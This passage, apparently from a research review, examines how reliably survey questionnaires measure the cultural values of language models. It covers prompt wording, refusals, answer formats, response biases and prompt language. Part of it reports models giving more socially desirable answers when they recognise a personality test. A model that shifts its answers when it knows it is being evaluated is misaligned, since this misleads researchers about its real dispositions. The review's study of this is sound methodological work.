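Size and price did not reliably predict how stable a model's answers were. GPT-4o's answers varied far more than those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, although both models come from OpenAI and received the same prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that GPT-4o may hedge or rephrase its answers in ways their software recorded as different responses, but they have no direct evidence for this.

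The ratio can overstate the noise because it adds the two noise terms. If sampling and wording vary independently, their variances add, and the combined standard deviation is √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²). For Yi-6B and the importance of God, that gives 1.78 instead of 2.47, and the ratio falls from 1.30 to 0.94, which passes. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as an upper bound on the noise. With the square-root formula, their published figures give about 37 failures out of 117, or roughly a third, instead of 49. For the GPT models, the sum also counts some sampling noise twice, because the 30 prompts ran at the default temperature and σ_prompt already includes sampling variation.

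The denominator is a bigger problem, because it depends on which models the researchers included. A model with noise of 1.8 points fails on abortion, where the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1.46, but passes on homosexuality, where the standard deviation is 2.16. Adding one model with unusual answers would raise the spread and improve every other model's ratio, even though those models hadn't changed. If all twelve models had the same values, the spread would shrink towards zero and even slightly noisy models would fail.

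The ratio therefore tests whether models can be told apart from one another. Placing a model among countries requires comparing its noise with the spread between countries, which can be much smaller than the spread between models. On the trust item, GPT-4o-mini narrowly passes with a ratio of 0.99, because its noise is 0.43 and the spread between models is 0.44. If the share of trusting people had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across countries, as in the earlier illustration, the same noise would give a ratio of about 2.9.

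A ratio above 1 also applies only to a single answer, and averaging over many prompts gives a steadier result. If the 30 prompts were independent draws from all reasonable wordings, the wording error in Yi-6B's average answer about God would be 0.99/√30, or about 0.18 points. But averaging doesn't remove a shift that all the prompts share, such as the effect of being written in the same tone.

Nguyen and Ahmad recommend excluding items with a ratio above 1 before drawing cultural conclusions. This is reasonable for single questions, but it would make the map nearly unusable. The map needs all ten items, and every model except Qwen2.5-3B would lose at least one. Qwen2.5-3B's answers are steady, but they place it above the top edge of the chart.

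### Refusals as missing data

If a model never answers a question, recording its standard deviation as zero would count the refusal as perfect reliability. Nguyen and Ahmad instead treat the ratio as undefined when there are too few valid answers. Llama3.1-8B gave no valid answer on homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B gave none on national pride.

The missing answers tend to concern the contested topics on which countries differ most, and developers often train models to avoid giving opinions on those topics. Leaving out the models that refuse could therefore bias a study towards models with fewer restrictions. Filling in a middle answer for each refusal is no better, because it records a moderate opinion that the model didn't give and makes that opinion look stable.

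Partial refusals cause subtler errors. AceGPT-7B answered the question about God under only four of the 30 prompts. Its σ_prompt was zero because those four answers were identical. Over the ten seeds, it gave five valid answers with a standard deviation of 4.67, close to the largest possible for five answers on a ten-point scale. The highest ratio in the study, 5.56 for AceGPT-7B on abortion, is based on five valid answers across the seeds and nine across the prompts.

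Tao and colleagues had attributed the GPT models' position to their training data. AceGPT-7B could help test this explanation because its developers trained it further on Arabic text, so it might be expected to land nearer to Arab countries. But it refused the national pride item and therefore had no position. As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad filled in the midpoint for that item and got a position of about (0.5, 1.5), near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe and far from any in the Middle East or North Africa. They don't endorse this estimate, and because it depends on an invented answer, it is weak evidence against the training-data explanation. The model also didn't refuse every time, answering the national pride question five times out of ten when the researchers repeated one prompt at temperature 1.

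Rewording one question changed which of the ten items looked least reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B often refused the original wording. With that paraphrase, the item was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45 and a maximum of 7.31. When they restored the survey's own question, "How important is God in your life?", the median fell to 0.95 and abortion became the noisiest item. They conclude that the paraphrase had hidden AceGPT-7B's refusals. That can't be the whole explanation, because one model's refusals should hardly move a median across twelve models, unless they affect the denominator that all the models share. More likely, the change in wording also changed other models' answers.

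### Changing the answer format

Khan and colleagues gave five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA with four answer options each. They kept the questions the same but reversed the order of the options in one comparison. In another, they asked for either the number of the chosen option or its full text.

They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the effects of the format changes with the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data, which was 0.114. The effects were often larger than this, so a change that doesn't alter the meaning can shift a model's answers by more than countries typically differ.

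The benchmark is low, however. One step on a four-point scale is 0.333 after conversion, so 0.114 is only about a third of a step. If a model moved one step in the same direction on a third of the questions, its average would shift by about that much. The result reflects the similarity of national averages as much as the instability of the models. The measure of the effect is conservative because it weights each format's average by its share of the answers. When two formats have equally many answers, this halves the difference between them.

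Khan and colleagues then tested whether the preferences models reveal in a task are any steadier. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs, each in two contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. This gave 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models rated the letters while the researchers varied the format.

Switching the rating scale between four, five and six points changed the ratings significantly on five of the six dimensions, but the effects were small, with sizes between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest effect came from asking the model for reasons, which changed the ratings by 0.77 on long-term versus short-term orientation and by 0.015 on power distance. The results also depended on whether the model compared two letters directly or rated them separately, and on whether the prompt described it as a hiring manager, a job applicant or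 a career coach. A manager and an applicant may have good reasons to prefer different letters, so the effect of the role is weaker evidence of instability than the other effects.

### Adding a neutral option

The clearest example of format shaping a conclusion is a claim about how GPT-4o values human lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported that the model valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. They asked the model to choose between outcomes involving different numbers of people from different countries, then fitted a curve for each country in which value rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. They used these curves to calculate how many lives in one country were worth a given number in another. They described the results as evidence of "deeply ingrained biases".

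Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer to save a person from one country or a person from another. They tested every pair of eleven countries, presenting each pair in both orders. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option every time, so all eleven countries received the same score.

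Khan and colleagues did not exactly replicate the original study, because they compared single lives and averaged the ratings instead of estimating exchange rates. Their result still undermines the claim that GPT-4o generally ranks lives by nationality, since the ranking disappeared when the model could decline to rank.

This doesn't show that the model treats all lives equally. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, so a simple preference for the first or second option should mostly cancel out, and the forced choices seem to contain some real pattern. A model could also have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer and still favour some countries in a task where nobody asks about nationality. Both results probably describe correctly what GPT-4o does in that format. Deciding which one better describes its values would take evidence from outside the questionnaire.

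### Reasoning before the answer

In most survey studies, researchers ask the model for only a number, but people rarely use chatbots that way. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Libovický compared the two formats and found that the effect depended on how the researcher generated the answer. These are the mean squared differences from the US averages for two of the four models, with English prompts.

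| Model and decoding | Number only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, greedy | 0.094 | 0.188 |
| Mistral 7B, sampled | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B, greedy | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| EuroLLM 9B, sampled | 0.059 | 0.125 |

For comparison, the difference between the United States and Britain is 0.009, and between the United States and Iran 0.046. With reasoning and sampling, Mistral 7B is about as close to the United States as some other Western countries are, but with greedy decoding instead of sampling, it is four times as far away as Iran. Taking square roots gives a typical error of 15% of the scale with sampling and 43% with greedy decoding.

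Libovický recommends combining reasoning with sampling because this comes closest to ordinary use and often gives the best match with survey data. The first reason is stronger, because a closer match to a country's survey data is not evidence that the model has been measured more accurately. Reasoning also made EuroLLM's match worse when its answers were sampled. Some of the improvement from sampling may come from averaging, since the mean of many varied answers tends to lie towards the middle of the scale, where many national averages also lie.

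Newer models seem less affected by reasoning. Didenko and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of five models, which then made the same choice as before in 90% to 97% of cases. Reasoning had large effects in the cover-letter task, but that experiment used older models and asked for a rating instead of a choice between two options. Its prompt also told models to reason first but showed an answer template with the rating above the reasoning, so a model that followed the template would have given its rating before any reasons.

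### How consistent people are

People also change their answers when a question is reworded. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested whether models do so more than people. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including paraphrases and translations. One pair of paraphrases was "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" They also gave all the paraphrases of some questions to 81 people and measured how consistent each person was.

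Models with at least 34 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) were at least as consistent as the human participants. This was also true across different questions about the same topic, in a comparison with 84 people. On a measure of inconsistency where a complete reversal scores about 0.46, the average across topics was 0.19 for Llama 3 and 0.29 for people. Both people and chat models were very consistent about women's rights and much less so about euthanasia, so unstable answers about abortion or euthanasia are not unique to models.

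The comparison with people favours the models somewhat, because Moore and colleagues recorded a person's answer as a definite choice but a model's answer as a set of probabilities. If a model's probability of supporting euthanasia drops from 60% to 40% between two paraphrases, its most likely answer has reversed, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who switches from yes to no gets a divergence of 1.

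Their questions also mostly asked whether the respondent supports or opposes something. A model whose answer moves from 9 to 7 on a ten-point scale would count as perfectly consistent on such a question, but as noisy according to Nguyen and Ahmad. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Large models usually stay on the same side of an issue when the wording changes, but the strength of their answers is much less stable.

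Many people are about that consistent, but a survey doesn't need each person to be consistent, because it averages many people's answers. The standard deviation of answers on a scale from 1 to 10 can hardly exceed 4.5, so the random error in the average of 1,004 Andorrans is at most about 0.14 points, however inconsistent each person is. Wording can still shift the average. In an example from Schwartz, replacing one item changed how many people counted as materialists. But if respondents in every country receive the same questionnaire, much of that shift may cancel out when researchers compare countries. Neither protection applies to a model, because it is a single respondent and its prompt contains instructions that no human respondent received.

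### Why the broad result survives

The self-expression result holds up despite this variation because it requires little precision. Under the neutral prompt, Mistral-7B has a horizontal position of 3.66, compared with 0.38 for a country with average answers. Even if its tone shift of 2.41 units had been entirely towards survival values, Mistral-7B would have ended up at 1.25, still in the self-expression half. But the same shift is more than enough to change which country or model is nearest to it.

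The result is less secure for Gemma2-2B, at 0.88, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 1.28, because they are near the line. The neutral prompt does not seem to have created the pattern, since the friendly and combative prompts moved models further into the self-expression half on average.

Model rankings show a similar pattern. Didenko and colleagues did not test rewordings, but when they varied the model's role in their scenarios, large differences between models persisted, while small ones often didn't. Averaged over all the models, the share of answers they counted as secular or emancipative (favouring personal autonomy and equality) rose from 57% when the model acted as an agent to 80% when it judged someone else's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still ranked first or second on both axes in every role, but some models in the middle moved 9 to 14 places out of 20.

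Consistent answers across many prompts are evidence only against errors caused by the features that the prompts varied. Nguyen and Ahmad's 30 prompts left every question and answer scale unchanged, so a model that tended to choose high numbers regardless of the topic would do so under all of them. In Didenko and colleagues' scenarios, the secular or emancipative choice was the second option in 129 of the 141 cases where a word-based check could identify it, and the order never changed in the main experiment. A model that consistently preferred the second option would therefore have looked consistently secular and emancipative.

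## Answers driven by the response scale rather than the question

A response style is a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the item says. Four styles matter most for value surveys. Acquiescence means agreeing with statements, extreme responding means choosing the ends of the scale, midpoint responding means choosing the middle, and socially desirable responding means giving the answer other people would approve of.

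Suppose a respondent holds mildly traditional views about authority and rates four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "Children should obey their parents" and "Citizens should respect their leaders" are forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates a more traditional outlook. "Children should question their parents" and "Citizens should challenge their leaders" are reverse-keyed, so agreement indicates a less traditional one. A researcher scores the reverse-keyed items by subtracting each answer from 6.

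| How the respondent answers | Obey parents | Question parents | Respect leaders | Challenge leaders | Score, forward-keyed items only | Score, all four items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By content alone | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| With acquiescence | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| With extreme responding | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| With midpoint responding | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| To please an interviewer who admires independence | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

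Acquiescence and extreme responding look identical on the forward-keyed items alone. The reverse-keyed items separate them and bring the acquiescent respondent's score back to 4. They don't help with the last row, because an honest respondent with untraditional views would give the same answers. Psychologists try to catch such answers with separate scales of statements that are too good to be true. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes one from the Marlowe–Crowne scale: "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake".

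### Response styles in people

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that acquiescence has an effect of around 10% in human surveys. One explanation is that people are reluctant to contradict a questionnaire that seems authoritative.

Acquiescence also differs between countries. Smith (2004), in *Acquiescent Response Bias as an Aspect of Cultural Communication Style*, compared several multinational surveys and found that the countries where people agreed most readily tended to be the same in each. Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues (2005), in *The Relation Between Culture and Response Styles*, studied 19 countries and found that people acquiesced less in more individualist countries and gave more extreme answers in countries with high power distance. Harzing's (2006) study of 26 countries, *Response Styles in Cross-National Survey Research*, found that people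 chose more middle answers when the questionnaire was in English rather than their own language.

Some apparent differences in values are differences in response style. Suppose people in two countries have the same average view of authority, 3.0 on the five-point scale, but acquiescence adds 0.2 points in one country and 0.6 in the other. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give averages of 3.2 and 3.6, and the second country would look more traditional.

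The usual remedy is balanced keying, which uses equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items so that a habit of agreeing cancels out. But reverse-keyed items often contain a negation that hurried respondents miss, and a statement and its supposed opposite may not be true opposites. For example, many parents want their children both to obey and to ask questions.

Researchers can also centre the answers by subtracting each respondent's average over the whole questionnaire from each answer. Schwartz recommends this for the PVQ. If one person rates four values 6, 6, 5 and 5 and another rates them 4, 4, 3 and 3, both get 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. This helps if the first person's ratings are higher only because of a tendency to agree. But if all four values matter more to that person, centring hides the difference. It also forces the scores to add up to zero, so one value can rise only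 if another falls, and it does not correct for extreme responding.

### Separating a trait from a response bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used the logic of balanced keying to test how much of the difference between models comes from response style. They describe each answer x as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε.

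Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the respondent's level of the trait. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b shifts all of a respondent's answers up or down by the same amount, and ε is random noise.

For a forward-keyed item, the equation reduces to x = θ + b + ε. For a reverse-keyed item, it becomes x = 2m − θ + b + ε. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, so the respondent's mean forward answer F and mean reverse answer R are

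F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b.

The trait has opposite signs in these two equations, while the bias has the same sign. Half the difference between the means therefore gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m.

A respondent might average 4.2 on forward-keyed items and 3.8 on reverse-keyed items, on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3. The trait score is then 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, and the bias is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0. This respondent is close to neutral on the trait but answers one point too high on both kinds of item. The forward-keyed items alone would give a trait score of 4.2, and the reverse-keyed items alone would give 6 − 3.8 = 2.2.

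The same reasoning works for a whole group of respondents. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F have a low R, and the correlation ρ between F and R is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, F and R rise together and the correlation is positive. Assuming that trait and bias are independent and that noise is negligible,

ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²),

where σ_b² and σ_θ² are the variances of bias and trait across respondents. Rearranging this gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

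σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_θ²) = (1 + ρ)/2.

The share is 0 when ρ is −1, one half when ρ is 0, and 1 when ρ is 1.

### Bias and trait in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models, 46 of them open-weight and ten proprietary, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. The inventory measures the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed one.

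For neuroticism, the correlation between mean scores on forward- and reverse-worded items was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variation among people and 84% among models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation among people and 81–90% among models. Without the five models that gave the same number to every item, the correlations still imply that bias accounted for 78–87% of the variation among models.

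The researchers then added 24 measures of attitudes to risk, for a total of 29 instruments. These included questionnaires and tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. The larger an instrument's share of reverse-keyed items, the less consistent the models' answers were, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 among people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero. A high alpha on a questionnaire keyed in one direction is therefore almost no evidence that a model has the trait.

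The 81–90% figure is the share of the differences between models that bias explains, not the share of any one model's answer. If all 56 models had the same strong trait and differed slightly in bias, the figure would be 100%. Similar training could have given the models a strong shared trait, but their estimated traits clustered near the middle of the scale, so it probably didn't.

More capable models are less biased. The proprietary models were as biased as the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Averaged over 14 instruments, their bias was 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open-weight models. The figure for the average person was 0.09, but this understates how biased individuals are, because opposite biases cancel when researchers average over thousands of respondents. Among the open-weight models, size made little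 difference.

None of the 29 instruments measures cultural values, so the percentages do not carry over to the World Values Survey or the VSM. Bias also varied by topic and was considerably larger on the risk instruments than on the personality inventory. Meyer and colleagues treated each model as one respondent in its default state, at temperature 0, and their equation has no term for extreme or midpoint responding. The reason for distrusting a questionnaire whose items are all scored in the same direction still applies to value surveys.

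### Favourite letters and favourite words

Some of the models that Meyer and colleagues tested leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones, so the bias they measured is not acquiescence in the usual sense. Earlier studies of specific response biases also found that models differ.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. They varied which answer was paired with each letter and recorded the probability that the models gave each letter. The models tended to favour the letter "A", small models most strongly. After the researchers averaged over all the answer orders, the models without post-training spread their answers almost evenly over the options, whatever the question. GPT-4's answers came closest to the census responses, but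 on 19 of the 25 questions they were still closer to an even spread.

A model that answers at random can falsely appear aligned with a population, because its answers will look most similar to those of whichever population is most evenly divided. On the abortion item, that would be Andorra rather than Ethiopia. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern on the Pew and WVS questions that Durmus and colleagues had used, which gives an alternative explanation for some of the early results about whose opinions models share. This explanation applies less well to recent models, which rarely spread their answers evenly and are more likely to keep choosing the same answer.

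Models also differ in which answer letter they favour. In a review of this research, Didenko and colleagues describe an experiment in which the correct answers were spread evenly across four letters. One model chose A 35% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C 32% of the time. Telling a model that the options are in random order does not remove the bias. Rotating the options and averaging the results does, but a question with four options then takes four times as many queries.

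Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested acquiescence more directly. They reworded 176 two-option questions from Pew surveys of Americans so that they suggested the first option, for example with "Wouldn't you agree that…?" Six of nine models became significantly more likely to choose that option, as people would. One became significantly less likely to choose it, and the other two barely changed. But typing errors, which people ignore, often had larger effects. The new wording moved GPT-3.5 Turbo about 6 percentage points towards the suggested answer, while three kinds of typing error moved it 12 to 29 points away.

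Braun considered "Wouldn't you agree" ambiguous and tested plainer wordings on five newer models, including GPT-4o, with questions about legal texts. In a neutral version, the models chose between two named options, such as "valid" and "void". When Braun instead asked "Is this clause valid?" in English, the models answered "no" between 31% and 203% more often than they had answered "void". Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards "no" whether it means agreeing or disagreeing. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

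Braun's own counts suggest a different conclusion. The neutral version may have favoured "valid" because it came first, which could explain the rise in "no". A better test compares "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" with "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", which work like a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of them, so half its answers are "yes". These are the results for the 3,394 English questions.

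| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree…?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree…?" | "Yes" as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 49% |

Four models lean towards "yes" on this test, and GPT-4o has almost no bias. This counts against a general bias towards "no", but it is not strong evidence of human-like acquiescence, because the double negative may have confused some models and answers about contracts may not resemble answers about values. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models strongly favour "yes" and others strongly favour "no", which fits the two-sided bias that Meyer and colleagues found.

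### Middle answers

Recent models tend to avoid the ends of a scale. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as substitutes for survey respondents, found that people gave extreme answers 27% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 2.4% of the time. Every model chose the midpoint at least as often as people did. The typical general-purpose model differed only modestly from people in acquiescence, by 0.21 human standard deviations, but the difference reached 3.54 standard deviations in one of the "decision models" that the audit also covered.

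A model that tends to choose middle answers can appear to share a country's values. For example, a model that alternates between 5 and 6 on every ten-point item would average 5.5 on abortion, which is 0.6 points from the Andorran mean, 2.0 from the Malaysian, 3.4 from the Egyptian and 3.8 from the Ethiopian. It would count as closest to Andorra even though its answers reflect no view on abortion.

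Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey and scored each model's closeness to each person from 0 to 1. The models were closer to richer and better educated people. As a check, the study also included an imaginary model that always answers at the midpoint of the scale. This model was also closer to some groups than to others, because some groups give less extreme answers. But its pattern differed enough from that of the real models that midpoint answers could not explain the overall result, although they may matter for particular groups.

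A model with no opinions could plausibly score as well as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5. If people's answers were spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always chose 3 would score at least 0.7. Over the 45 questions that every model answered, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.70 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.58. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored lower with people who gave more extreme answers, which Wightman and colleagues take as a sign that it favours the middle. They conclude that the score for a particular model and group "does not carry much meaning", because it shifted when they resampled the models' answers, whereas the differences between groups were stable.

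### How the value surveys are keyed

The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items, so agreeing that a described person is "like me" always raises the score for some value. A model that rates every portrait half a point too high will therefore seem, in its raw scores, to hold all ten values more strongly than it does. Centring, which subtracts the model's average rating from each score, removes this error because the average is also half a point too high.

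Hofstede's indices are partly protected against response-scale effects because every formula subtracts the answer to one item from the answer to another. If a model answers 3 to everything, the differences are zero and the index equals the constant C. If it adds half a point to every answer, the subtraction cancels the shift.

This protects against a preference for high or low numbers, but extreme responding still distorts an index, because a model that answers 1 and 5 instead of 2 and 4 doubles the difference. Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing, can also distort an index. Item 20 asks how often subordinates fear contradicting their boss, with answers from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Item 23 is about avoiding arrangements with two bosses, with answers from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Acquiescence lowers the answer to item 23 but doesn't affect item 20. The power distance formula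 multiplies the difference between the two answers by 25, so lowering the answer to item 23 by one point raises the index by 25.

The result can still be meaningless after the bias is cancelled. A model that gives the same answer to every question still gets a profile, in which each index equals its constant. If a researcher sets the constants near 50, that profile will be closest to countries with middling scores, much as the models that Sukiennik and colleagues tested came closest to India.

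The items on the Inglehart–Welzel map have scales of different lengths that run in different directions. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) lists the wording and scales of six of them, including these four.

| Item | First option | Last option |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 1, very happy | 4, not at all happy |
| Trust | 1, most people can be trusted | 2, need to be very careful |
| Signing petitions | 1, have done | 3, would never do |
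| Justifiability of abortion | 1, never | 10, always |

The item on homosexuality has the same ten-point scale as the one on abortion, so a model that always picks the first option moves towards self-expression on happiness, trust and petitions, and towards survival on homosexuality. These effects do not cancel, because the map measures each answer against the spread between countries. In the earlier illustration, choosing trust put a model five standard deviations above the average country. An answer of 1 on abortion is only 1.4 standard deviations below the average of the four countries in the first table, and the figure for homosexuality is unlikely to be several times larger. A model that has no values and always picks the first option would probably land in the self-expression half of the map.

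Most real models also fall in that part of the map, but this habit is unlikely to be the main reason. The models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested favoured the last option, which is the most survival-oriented answer on happiness, trust and petitions. In Didenko and colleagues' scenarios, the models chose the secular or emancipative option more often than not, although it usually came second. A preference for the first option could produce the map result but not the scenario result, and a preference for the last option could not easily produce the map result. A habit of giving socially desirable answers could produce both.

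### Socially desirable answers

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found that models' answers depended on how many questions they saw at once. The researchers gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, starting a new session for each batch of questions. When the batches grew from one question to twenty, GPT-4's scores rose on the four traits that people generally admire and fell on neuroticism. The average change was 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. GPT-4's agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41.

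Larger batches also made it easier for the models to recognise the questionnaire. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test, its answers changed about as much as when it saw five questions together. Paraphrasing the items made little difference, so the effect does not depend on memorising their exact wording.

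Acquiescence explains only part of the shift toward desirable answers. The average shift was 0.76 points when Salecha and colleagues made all the items forward-keyed, and 0.37 when they made them all reverse-keyed. If the models had only become more likely to agree with any statement, reversing the items would have reversed the shift. If the effects of desirability and acquiescence add together, and each is about equally strong across traits, the desirability effect is the average of the two shifts, or a little under 0.6 points.

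These were models from 2023 and early 2024, but later results are similar. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, asked four models to answer four health questionnaires as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 cases, the answers were healthier when the model saw the whole questionnaire than when it saw each item separately. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. Both exceptions were on the alcohol questionnaire, where GPT-4o mini reported drinking more. O'Malley notes that the longer prompt could have changed the answers for other reasons, for example by making the model write more clinically.

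GPT-5 also shows the desirable profile. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, it scored 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with human averages of 3.55 and 3.04. Its extraversion score of 3.10 was slightly below the human average of 3.18, so it did not choose the most flattering answer every time.

Models can recognise both value questionnaires and personality tests. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the 40-item PVQ. When the researchers removed the most informative word from each PVQ item, the models supplied it 57% of the time on average, the highest rate of the four. The models were also very good at naming the value each item measures. When asked for an answer that would produce a given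 score, they missed by an average of 0.35 points on the six-point scale, compared with 2.17 expected from random answers.

Han and colleagues call this strong contamination, but the tests partly measure reading ability, since anyone who understands English could guess that "It is important to her to have a good time" concerns pleasure. When the models had to write out the PVQ items from their numbers alone, their versions resembled the originals slightly less than a general definition of each value did. The experiment shows that models can produce a desired PVQ profile, but not that they do so without being asked. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey over the WVS partly out of concern about familiarity, although their questions include the European survey's short PVQ.

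Meyer and colleagues' method cannot detect socially desirable answering as a bias. A respondent who wants to seem calm disagrees with "I worry about things" and agrees with "I keep my cool". Suppose the honest answer to both is 3 and desirability shifts each by one point, so the first answer (F) is 2 and the second (R) is 4. The trait estimate is 3 + (2 − 4)/2 = 2, and the bias estimate is (2 + 4)/2 − 3 = 0, so the whole shift counts as low neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that desirability therefore can't explain the large bias they found. In their main test, they also showed the models each item in a separate chat, the condition in which Salecha and colleagues found the weakest desirability effect.

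The same problem affects the self-expression result. Training a model to be a pleasant assistant could lead it to report that it is happy, trusts people and tolerates homosexuality, and all three answers move it towards self-expression on the map. These answers are a response style if the model gives them only when it recognises a survey, but calling them its values is more reasonable if it leans the same way in ordinary conversation and advice. Balanced keying cannot distinguish these cases, because a model that favours the approved answer can choose it at either end of the scale.

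## How prompt language and an assigned nationality change the answers

A model that has learned to give answers people approve of might answer the same question differently in English and Arabic, because readers of the two languages may approve of different answers. Suppose a model rates the justifiability of abortion at 7 in English, 4 in Arabic, and 5 when prompted to answer as an average Japanese person. Researchers have calculated alignment scores from all three kinds of answer, but it is not obvious which, if any, is the model's own.

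### Default, knowledge and role-play

A model's default disposition is how it answers when the prompt doesn't specify whose views to give. This differs from its ability to predict what other people would say and from how it answers when assigned a role.

| Prompt | What the answer mainly reflects |
|---|---|
| How justifiable is abortion, from 1 to 10? | Default disposition |
| What percentage of Japanese adults would choose each number from 1 to 10? | Knowledge of other people's answers |
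| Answer as a Japanese person. How justifiable is abortion, from 1 to 10? | Role-play |

A Finnish sociologist could give her own opinions, estimate Japanese opinion, or role-play a Japanese respondent, and nobody would mistake her estimate for her own view. Role-play draws on her knowledge of Japanese opinion, but it can fail even when she has that knowledge, because she may slip back into her own opinions or exaggerate the part.

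A model's default answers are hard to measure. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, gave ten models 63 items from the VSM and the WVS in eleven languages. When the prompt named no perspective, the models switched between answering as people and answering as AI systems. Asked how important leisure time is, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes chose "not at all important" because, it said, an AI doesn't need leisure. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté excluded these answers from their comparisons and used a version that asked the model to reply "from the perspective of a human". That instruction is itself a mild form of role-play, like the "average human being" in Tao and colleagues' prompt.

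### Asking in the country's language

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté paired each language with one country, such as Arabic with Egypt and Persian with Iran. For each WVS question or VSM dimension, they measured how closely the models' answers rose and fell with people's answers across the eleven countries, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect match. These are the average correlations over the ten models, all from 2024 or earlier.

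| Prompt | VSM dimensions | WVS questions |
|---|---|---|
| Country's language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Country's language, with a nationality | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, with a nationality | 0.53 | 0.44 |

On the WVS questions, changing the prompt language made the answers vary almost as much as changing the assigned nationality in English did. But most of this variation had little to do with how the countries differ. When the prompt assigned a nationality, using that country's language as well made the answers match the country less closely.

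A second comparison used each country's pattern of answers across 23 WVS questions. The table shows how closely the models' pattern matched those of the country's own people and of Germans.

| Country | Its language: own people | Its language: Germans | English with nationality: own people | English with nationality: Germans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
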